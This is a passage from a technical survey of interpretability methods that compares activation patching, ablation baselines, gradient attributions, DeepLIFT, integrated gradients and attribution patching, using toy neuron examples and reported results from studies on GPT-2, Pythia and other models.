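The network's hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) on x = 1 and (3, 0, 3) on x = 3. Suppose the run on x = 1 is patched from the run on x = 3 along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The difference between the runs lies partly along this direction because h₁ differs. The patch spreads that part over both neurons, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as for x = 3, because the patch activates h₂, which no input ever does.

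The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. Patching along a direction in one MLP layer, trained to have a large effect, cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching that layer's whole activation strengthened the preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output reduced the 46.7% effect to 13.5%, whereas the effect would have survived if the rest of the direction had carried the signal.

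In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-neuron network are artificial, because rotating the axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

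In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address the dispute by comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state, which copies the entire state at the same place and involves no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In one small language model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, instead of maximising its own, removed most of the excess, which points to the training objective as the main cause, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. The comparison would not reveal the illusion in the three-neuron network, though, because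 the illusory direction and the whole state have exactly the same effect there.

Patching one neuron at a time avoids the problem in that network. Patching h₁ has no effect, patching h₂ changes nothing because its value is the same in both runs, and patching h₃ produces the full effect. There are also no weights to train when patching a single neuron.

Patching still has a milder version of the problem. If a parent equals p − q, and a second input raises p by 5 and q by 4, patching p alone raises the parent by 5, while patching both raises it by only 1. The larger figure correctly measures the effect of changing p alone, but under a mixture of activations that neither input produces. Patching the whole layer as well, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, shows how much of that effect the other neurons normally cancel.

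### Pruning down to a pathway

Some researchers use pruning to look for the neurons behind a response. They search for the smallest set of neurons that still produces the response when all the others are set to zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that such a set may have little to do with how the network processed the input.

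In Case B, if pruning removes c early, the silent parent becomes active and can end up in the final set, even though it passed nothing on in the intact network.

Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad algorithm to show an extreme case of this. At each step it removes the active neuron with the smallest gradient-times-activation score and leaves silent neurons alone. They ran it on 1,000 photographs with VGG-16, an image classifier, until a tenth of the neurons remained. About 69% of those had been silent in the intact network, compared with about 8% of the neurons selected by a published pruning method. When they generated images to excite the pathways from the bad algorithm, the images showed nothing related to the original photograph.

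The proposed remedy is to score every neuron in the intact network, using gradient times activation or integrated gradients, and keep the highest-scoring ones. With a zero baseline, a neuron with zero activation scores zero and is excluded. Images generated from the resulting pathways showed the relevant objects, such as the figs in a photograph of figs.

The criticism applies to long series of removals, each made in a network that earlier removals have already altered, but not to removing one child from an intact network. It applies in part to Shapley values, because all of a's credit in case B comes from a network without c. This is a fault only if a measure of contribution should exclude how a parent behaves without its inhibitor.

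### Counting the runs

For a parent many layers above its children, ablation takes one run per child, while a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the children. Gradients are therefore more practical until the candidates have been narrowed down. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons at every token, so ablating them one at a time would take at least that many runs per prompt.

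The comparison looks different for all the pairs between two layers. One run with a child removed shows how every parent responds, so d children take d runs, whatever the number of parents. Gradients work the other way round, with one backward pass per parent. For two layers of d neurons each, and integrated gradients with m steps, the counts are roughly as follows, leaving out the few ordinary runs that each method also needs:

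| What to measure | Ablation | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children of one parent | d runs | 1 backward pass | m backward passes |
| Every child's effect on every parent | d runs | d backward passes | m × d backward passes |
| Every single connection's effect on the output | d² runs | about d backward passes | about m × d backward passes |

Ablation takes so much compute in the third row because the researcher has to run the rest of the network once for each of the d² connections, each time changing only what one parent receives from one child.

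A discussion below Apollo Research's post on integrated gradients conflates the last two rows. One reader asks whether integrated gradients is simply slower than ablation. A reply says that scoring all pairs between two layers takes d² forward passes by ablation, but a number of backward passes proportional to d by integrated gradients. This is wrong for effects on the parents' activations. With d = 1,000 and ten steps, ablation takes 1,000 runs and integrated gradients takes 10,000 backward passes. Another reply also gives d² for ablation, but specifies that the goal is to measure the effect of every patch on the loss, for which d² is right.

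In the second row, ablation takes slightly less computation than gradient times activation, because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Measuring direct effects takes the same number of runs, since a researcher can hold every other neuron's output at its original value during the run and record what each parent would have computed. Once a quick-to-compute score has narrowed a model down to 1,000 neurons, about 1,000 runs are enough to measure all their effects on one another.

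Ablation again takes many runs when children interact. Removing every pair among 1,000 children takes about 500,000 runs, and each random order in a Shapley estimate takes up to 1,000.

### All the methods on the three cases

The table gives both children's scores under every method that depends only on the parent and its children, all with a zero baseline. Conductance is missing because it also depends on how the earlier layers produce the children.

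| Method | Case A: a, b | Case B: a, c | Case C: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × activation | 4, 1 | 4, −6 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.6, 0.4 | 2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer | 1.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Single ablation | 2, 1 | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
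| Shapley value | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| *Parent's change from the baseline* | *2* | *0* | *1* |

All the methods rank a above b in case A, and the four whose scores sum to the parent's change in every case (Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients and Shapley) differ by only 0.1.

Of those four, only RevealCancel and Shapley values detect the inhibitor in Case B. Ablation also detects it, giving −4 because removing c raises the parent by 4. The Shapley value of −2 is the average of one removal that has this effect and one that has none, so no single experiment changes the parent by 2.

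In case C, gradient times activation and ablation both give zero. A score that takes little compute can therefore match single ablations perfectly and still miss the same children as they do.

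## Should contributions add up, and from what baseline?

The ablation effects in case A sum to 3, but the parent's activation is only 2. Some researchers consider such a mismatch a fault, while others see no reason why scores should sum to the parent's change. The size of that change also depends on the baseline from which it is measured.

### Whether completeness is worth having

In the comments on Apollo Research's post on integrated gradients, one reader says that nobody needs completeness and doubts that any sensible method can have it. The reader extends this doubt to attribution in general, including in decision making. A co-author of the post asks whether the reader also distrusts Shapley values, and argues that completeness keeps scores properly normalised and that scores not bounded in some way are not really "attributions". Both say they are not confident.

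The earlier sigmoid example, in which either of two children can raise the parent from 0.5 to almost 1, is a good test of the two positions. The table shows the score of the first child, whose activation is 100 throughout.

| Measure | Second child at 0 | Second child at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the parent's change (DeepLIFT) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Effect of removing the first child | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of adding it when the other is at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
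| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Weight × activation, at the pre-activation | 100 | 100 |

The DeepLIFT score supports the critic. The first child's score halves, even though neither the child nor its weight has changed, because its score and another child's must now add up to 0.5. Adding the first child changes the parent by 0.5 if added before the other child and by 0 if added after. The score of 0.25 is the average of the two, and no experiment on the first child changes the parent by that amount.

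However, giving up completeness doesn't necessarily make the score independent of the second child. When the second child becomes active, the effect of removing the first falls further, from 0.5 to 0. The effect of adding the first child alone stays at 0.5, but when both children are active, their individual effects sum to 1, twice the parent's actual rise. This supports the author's point about normalisation.

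The point about bounds is weaker because completeness fixes only the total. Complete scores cannot exceed the parent's change if none is negative, but they can be far larger if their signs are mixed. In the variant of case B with c just below 4/3, for example, integrated gradients gave scores close to 4 and −4 although the parent was barely active. The effect of removing a neuron, by contrast, can never exceed the range of the parent's activation, which is 1 for a sigmoid.

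Completeness is most useful for statements about shares, such as that a child supplied 80% of the parent's change, or that the ten children in a graph account for 1.8 of a change of 2. The attribution flow that Arora and colleagues compute needs this property because it multiplies a child's fraction of the parent by the parent's own score. The ablation effects from case A would give fractions of 100% and 50%, which add up to 150%. But with completeness, a child's score can fall because another child became active, so comparing its scores across inputs can mislead.

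Ablation scores come from experiments that anyone can repeat, but they need not add up to the total, and redundant children can all score zero. Scoring at the pre-activation, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, avoids this conflict but measures contributions to the pre-activation rather than to the neuron's output.

Even Apollo Research gives up completeness when it summarises scores across many inputs. It takes their root mean square rather than their average, because scores of 3 and −3 on two inputs would average to zero and hide a strong connection, whereas their root mean square is 3. The summary scores no longer add up, although the scores on each individual input still do.

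### One choice under two names

An ablation replaces a child's activation x with some value x′, while an attribution method measures the child's change from a reference value x′. If the parent has only one child, ablation gives that child a score of y(x) − y(x′). Completeness requires attribution to give the same score, because the only child must account for the parent's whole change. Scoring from a reference of zero therefore treats a child at zero as absent, just as ablating it to zero does.

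*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) also connects the baseline of path methods with the idea of a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the reference among five choices that define an attribution method, and conclude that every method relies on assumptions. They survey scores for a model's inputs, but the argument applies equally to hidden children.

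The choice also enters the tests that researchers use to judge a circuit. Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the intact model − m with everything ablated)

where m is a measure of the model's output. The replacement value affects every term except the intact model's result, including the zero point of the scale. (They also report a quantity called completeness, which is unrelated to the adding up of scores. It measures how much of the behaviour remains after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.)

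When Arora and colleagues have no paired inputs, they score neurons against a baseline of zero but test the circuit by ablating neurons to their mean activations. These choices can conflict. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every input may score highly against zero, yet ablating it to its mean changes nothing, so it would take up a place in the circuit without improving faithfulness.

### Case A from a different baseline

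Suppose that child a has an activation of 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, while b is always 1. Both means are then 1. At those means, the parent's pre-activation is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so its activation is also 0. On the present input, a is 2 and the parent's activation is 2.

| Method | a, b from zero | a, b from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change in activation | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
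| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.6, 0.4 | 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.6, 0.4 | 2, 0 |
| Single ablation | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

With the mean as the baseline, all four methods agree. The parent's pre-activation moves from 0 to 2 without crossing the threshold, so the ReLU has a slope of 1 throughout, and the argument from the linear case applies. Only a changes, so all four methods credit it with the whole change.

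In this example, the choice of baseline affects the scores more than the choice of method. Every method gives b a positive score with a zero baseline and a score of zero with a mean baseline. Neither result is an error. Scores from a zero baseline explain why the parent is active at all, and b helps to overcome the threshold. With a mean baseline, they explain why the parent is more active than it would be with average children, and b cannot account for that because it never changes. The mean baseline in effect treats b as part of the bias, as if the parent were ReLU(2a − 2).

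The methods can still disagree when the baseline is the mean. If a and c in case B both have a mean of 1, the parent outputs 0 both at the baseline and on the present input. Gradient scores, Rescale and integrated gradients all give c a score of zero. But replacing c with its mean raises the parent from 0 to 1, so ablation gives c a score of −1.

### Zero, the mean and values from other inputs

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm the network's later computation. One is deletion, the loss of information that the child carried about the input, and the other is spoofing, where the new value supplies false information. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what other neurons indicate. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as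 possible.

The table compares the usual replacement values for a in Case A. It uses the same two kinds of input, with a = 0 or a = 2, and replaces only a. The last column gives the average squared error in the parent's activation over both kinds of input.

| Replacement for a | Value used when a = 2 | Effect when a = 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |
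| Resampling | 0 or 2 at random | 1 on average | 2 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

A baseline of **zero** requires no data, and for a ReLU neuron it means the neuron is inactive. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), which uses zero ablation in its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If a neuron's activation is normally between 4 and 6, zero is a strong and unusual signal. Li and Janson note that networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, are an exception because they learn to treat zero as missing information. Dropout also encourages redundant computation, which makes the network harder to interpret.

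**The mean** is the constant closest to the child's activation in squared error. If the rest of the computation is linear in the child, and its coefficients don't vary with the child, the mean also gives the smallest squared error in the output. The guarantee fails when there is a threshold. In case A, the mean of 1 leaves the parent inactive, just as 0 would, and a is never 1 on any input.

The mean used as a baseline can be taken over ordinary text, prompts for the task under study, or altered versions of those prompts. A neuron active on every geography question would keep its usual value under a mean taken over such questions, but would lose most of it under a mean taken over ordinary text.

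**Resampling** uses the child's activation on a randomly chosen other input, so the value is always one the child really takes. Its weakness is spoofing, where the substituted value gives the rest of the network false information about the input. Li and Janson describe a classifier that depends entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier should ideally give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Resampling also takes several runs to average out the random choice.

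**A matched counterfactual** comes from a second input that differs only in what the researcher wants to study. When the task is to supply a recipient's name, researchers replace the names in the prompt with others. When GPT-2 small must complete a year later than a given one, they change the given year to end in 01. The shared words keep most other activations consistent with the replacement, which reduces conflicting information. In the table, the error is largest because the replacement always sets a to its value from the opposite kind of input. This is sensible for measuring the effect of the difference between two inputs, but it doesn't simulate an absent child.

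Someone has to design the pairs, and there may be no suitable ones for general behaviours. A matched counterfactual also can't show the contribution of activations that the two inputs share. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt.

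### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by optimisation. They replace the component with the constant that leaves the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, averaged over the task:

x′ = the value that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the intact model

No replacement independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's loss is an average over the values it might take, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best of those values. The constant carries no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above this minimum to spoofing.

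For a hidden parent, the loss can be the squared error in its activation. In the table, the best constant for a is 1.5, which sets the parent to 1, halfway between its two normal values of 0 and 2. On the present input, the effect is 1, half the effect of replacing a with zero or its mean.

For the median component among the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, the loss on the recipient task under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. The measured loss therefore depends heavily on the replacement value, but this doesn't show that the optimal constant is the right choice, since it must give the lowest loss of the four by construction.

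The comparison with matched counterfactuals is more informative, because Li and Janson regard those as the best of the earlier measures when good pairs exist. The ranking of components under optimal ablation correlated at 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.83 for both resampling and mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. The sizes of the effects agreed less well. The median ratio was 89%, but the average loss over all components was 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactuals, so the two must differ greatly on some components with large effects.

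Circuits that researchers had worked out by hand provide further evidence. When Li and Janson used optimal ablation on the recipient task, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had a loss only 29% lower. With the other replacement values, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. If the manual analysis had found the important connections, these larger gaps probably reflect spoofing by the ablated parts.

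Li and Janson concede that tuned constants may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. No constant can be neutral if a child always conveys strong, exact information. The constant also depends on the task and the loss, so researchers studying individual neurons have to find a new one by gradient descent whenever either changes.

### States the network never enters

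A replacement value can be ordinary for the child and still produce a state no input causes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

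They prove that patching single neurons will eventually do this for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. In a box, each neuron can take any value in its range, whatever values the others take. Real neurons are far less independent. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so almost every internal intervention creates an unnatural state. Forbidding all such states would rule out ablation altogether.

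The useful question is whether the unnatural part matters. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later computation, for instance because the next weights cancel it out. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive in that context.

A small classifier with three ReLUs illustrates a hidden pathway. Class A inputs activate the first or second ReLU, class B inputs activate none, and the network outputs A whenever the sum of the three is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changes the output to A, but it does this by activating the third ReLU, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though the network never uses the third ReLU to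 recognise natural inputs.

An intervention can also look safe in one setting and not in another. In an extended version of the classifier, the same patch gives the answer A when an additional input is below 0.75, but a third answer, C, when that input is between 0.75 and 1. Without the patch, the input has to reach 1 to produce C.

The problem is smaller for the direct effect on one ReLU parent, because the parent's output depends only on its pre-activation and the ReLU formula applies to any value. But the new pre-activation may not be relevant. In case B, removing c raises it to 4, a value that may never occur if a and c are always active together. For total effects through many layers, unnatural combinations have more chances to activate something unusual.

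*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some evidence that real interventions can stay close to natural states. In Gemma 3, activations after steering, patching or adding noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions varied in length by about as much. Angle and length are crude measures, though, since a vector with thousands of entries can look normal on both and still be a combination that never occurs. A stronger argument is that the interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at several token positions, but the effect on the model's behaviour was specific to one of them, which general disruption would not explain.

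### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, fixing most weights at zero so that each neuron has few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low. They removed a node by setting its activation to its mean over the whole training distribution.

They took their standard from causal scrubbing, a stricter test that other researchers proposed in 2022. Any node outside the circuit must be able to take any value it had during training (resampling) without harming performance, and values the researcher considers equivalent in meaning must be interchangeable. In early experiments, the resampling condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

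Gao and colleagues answer three objections to the mean:

- It can push the model into unnatural states. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and that it should then harm performance much more often than help it.
- It can have unpredictable effects on measured performance. They expect these to make circuits look worse on average, not better.
- It can remove variation that the model needs. As a partial check, they ablated the circuit itself and confirmed that performance collapsed.

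The first reply is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for one found by searching. The search uses mean ablation, so it can select nodes that happen to work well with those particular mean values. Testing the finished circuit under resampling would show whether it depends on them.

They preferred mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. Patching made good scores easier to get, but the circuits it produced were unsatisfying and missed parts such as the copying of variable names. They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence would require some version of that test. Mean ablation here covers more of the circuit than paired patching but is a less strict test than resampling.

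### How often the choice changes the conclusion

In some experiments the replacement value hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every question, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value chosen for each input. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual in models of protein sequences and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

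*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that faithfulness scores can change substantially with the ablation method, so it tests its own sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that the method can matter more than the baseline. The task was to identify backup heads in GPT-2 small, which compensate when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 when the replacement value was zero, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with the mean. A ranking designed to reveal backups scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four baselines. A better baseline cannot reveal a backup that stays inactive until another head fails. Similarly, no choice of baseline made gradients and ablation agree about the inhibitor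 in case B.

### Why means break sums across layers

A baseline that works for one parent can fail when researchers chain scores through several layers. Completeness requires the children's scores to add up to the parent's change from its output when the children are at their baselines. If the parent's own baseline differs from that output, the totals no longer match across layers.

The mean has this problem whenever the parent is nonlinear. In case A, with a equal to 0 or 2 and b always 1, the parent is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, so its mean is 1, but it is 0 when its children are at their means. On the present input the parent is 2, so the children's scores sum to 2, although the parent is only 1 above its mean. If the parent feeds a later neuron with a weight of 3, its score for that neuron is 3, but the children's scores traced through the parent total 6.

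Apollo Research describes this inconsistency and says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. A baseline of zero can also fail. A sigmoid parent has an activation of 0.5 when its pre-activation is zero, so its children's scores add up to its change from 0.5, not from zero.

DeepLIFT avoids the mismatch because all its reference activations come from a single run of the network, so contributions add up at every layer. The hard part is then choosing one reference input that is neutral for every neuron.

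Another option is to compute complete scores against each of many real inputs and average them. Sarpong and Commey list such sampled references among the common choices. In case A, the score of a is 2 against a reference with a = 0, and 0 against a reference with a = 2. The average is 1, which equals the parent's present activation of 2 minus its mean of 1. The sums now match across layers because every reference comes from one consistent run. The computation grows with the number of references, and the scores measure the same thing as resampling, using values from other inputs to represent the child's absence.

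## How well cheap scores predict the effect of ablation on the output

If gradient-based scores reliably predicted the effects of ablation, researchers could skip most ablation runs. Several groups have tested whether they do by scoring a set of units, ablating or patching the same units, and comparing the scores with the measured effects. In these tests the parent is the network's output, usually the raw score or log-probability of one answer.

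### Early tests on classifiers

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scoring methods with ablation in two networks. In an Inception network, they took the ten filters that each method scored highest for each of 100 photographs, switched them off one at a time, and recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted class. They ran a similar comparison on a sentiment classifier with 256 filters. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the drops.

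| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence averages the gradient along the path from the baseline but does not multiply it by the child's change in activation. Its sign can therefore be wrong, as it often was in the sentiment network.

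Gradient times activation predicted the effect of ablation better than conductance, the method that Dhamdhere and colleagues were introducing. They call this result partly an artefact, because switching off one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. But gradient times activation is meant to predict the effect of a single removal, while conductance divides the output among the filters. The high correlations suggest that these networks respond almost linearly to the loss of one filter, but they are not evidence that conductance divides the output badly.

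Removing many neurons at once is a harder test because they can interact. Shrikumar and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the reference and set them all to their reference values. They then compared the change in the top class's score with the sum of the neurons' contributions.

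In the second layer, the average error was about 255 for conductance, for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and for gradient times change in activation. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in its fully connected layers had an error of 146. Its advantage was smaller in the first layer, where its error was 422 and the other three methods had errors of 454 to 459. Using 100 steps instead of 10 for conductance made no difference, so its error did not come from approximating the integral. RevealCancel probably did better because it allows for children that cancel each other. It took 15 seconds, while conductance with 10 steps took 564.

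### Edges in a small transformer

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges, the connections from one component to a later one. They checked the scores in a small transformer that completes the descriptions of functions in Python code, by patching what the later component received along each edge and reading the output.

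Attribution patching predicted the patching effects poorly, explaining only 27% of their variance (R² = 0.27). The slope of the fitted line was 0.531, so the estimates were roughly twice as large as the real effects. For the edges with the largest errors, Syed and colleagues gradually changed the edge's value from its value on one input to its value on the other. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the tangent line overestimated the total change. Child a's score in case A is too high for the same reason.

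Even so, the scores were good at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks they did better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. Inaccurate estimates can still do well on this test because it requires only that edges in the known circuit rank above the others, and an error such as doubling every estimate leaves the order unchanged. Syed and colleagues also warn that circuits found by hand are imperfect standards.

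Attribution patching would give every unit a score of zero if the output measure were KL divergence, a common measure of how far an intervention moves the model's predictions from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any intervention and can never be negative, so the original run is at a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Using the difference between two answers' raw scores avoids this problem.

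### Two causes of missed units

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ran a larger test on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of their experiments treated each MLP neuron at each token as a separate unit. By that count, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion units on a 1,024-token prompt.

They assumed that a researcher would patch units in order of their estimated effects, and counted the runs needed to find the units with the largest real effects. Overestimating a unit's effect wastes one run, but greatly underestimating it can cause the researcher to miss an important unit. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative they tried, such as patching units in blocks or in random subsets. A small minority of important units still ranked very low, for two reasons.

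Saturated attention is one case where a gradient-based estimate can be far too small. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and gives one a weight of 0.993, because its attention score is 5 higher than the other's. Patching the query changes this difference from 5 to −1, and the weight falls by 0.72, to 0.269. The slope at a difference of 5 is only about 0.0066, so the tangent line predicts a drop of 0.04.

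The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for every query and key in a model takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between routes. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 8 through one later layer, so its total effect is 2. If the linear approximation puts the indirect effect at −10, a 25% error, the neuron's score is zero.

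Kramár and colleagues handle this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer and blocks the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the negative effect gives 10, and blocking any other layer gives zero. The final score is 10 / 11, or about 0.9, which is still too low but no longer zero. Two of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most clearly in Pythia-12B had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

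AtP\* is attribution patching with both changes. The attention fix brought most of the improvement for queries and keys. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over many prompts.

They also offer a check for units that a ranking may have missed. The researcher patches random subsets of units and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given unit with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any missed unit. They tested only rankings and compute, so the study does not show how close the estimated effects were to the real ones.

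### Whole layers and relevance patching

Later work supports Nanda's early finding that attribution patching does badly on large components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching with RelP, their variant based on relevance propagation, on 100 pairs of prompts from a task in which the model supplies a recipient's name. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with those from activation patching.

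| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
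| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

The gap between 0.006 and 0.956 in GPT-2 large is the largest in the table. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP reached only 0.622 on MLP outputs. The two methods usually had similar scores on attention outputs, and attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 small. This version of RelP froze the normalisation factors and the gating factors of the activation functions but let gradients flow through the attention weights.

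Correlation is a limited measure of accuracy. It ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still get a correlation of 1. A few large, badly wrong scores can also bring it close to zero. For example, attribution patching is especially unreliable in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the token embedding.

Each unit in the table is the output of a whole layer at one token, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used single neurons in a second experiment, building circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits chosen with RelP were more faithful than those chosen with ten-step integrated gradients. This comparison tested whole sets of neurons, so it does not show how accurate the individual scores were.

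### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the error of attribution patching instead of only measuring it. Let M be the output measure, a the child's activation and δ the change that patching makes to it. Extending the Taylor approximation by one term gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ × M′(a) + ½ × δ² × M″(a) + remainder

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. The second term depends on the curvature M″ and is the main error when δ is small. The remainder is at most L × |δ|³ / 6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes between the two values.

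A unit such as an attention head outputs a vector, so its second derivatives form a matrix H, the Hessian, and the second term becomes ½ δᵀHδ. This matrix would be huge, but the formula needs only its product with δ. Backpropagating once more, this time through the gradient itself, gives that product directly. Zhang and Wang use it to define

corrected estimate = attribution patching estimate + ½ δᵀHδ

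reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution patching estimate|

A reliability score far below 1 means that the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. (The name is misleading, since a high score means low reliability.)

The correction is exact in the earlier example of a gated neuron with a single child, where the parent equals the square of the child's activation of 3. Removing the child changes the parent by −9, but the gradient estimate is −18. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 9 × 2 = 9 and the corrected estimate is −9. The reliability score is 9 / 18 = 0.5.

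The correction does nothing in cases A, B and C because their functions consist of straight pieces, so the second derivative is zero except at the corners. In case A, the score of a is twice the effect of removing it, but the reliability score is zero, which wrongly suggests that the score is accurate. The derivation assumes a smooth function, as GELU and SiLU are in most language models. Even then, the correction can fail if the function is nearly straight at the starting point and bends sharply further on.

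For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each step. The error bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They tested the methods on attention heads. The table shows the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one.

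| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
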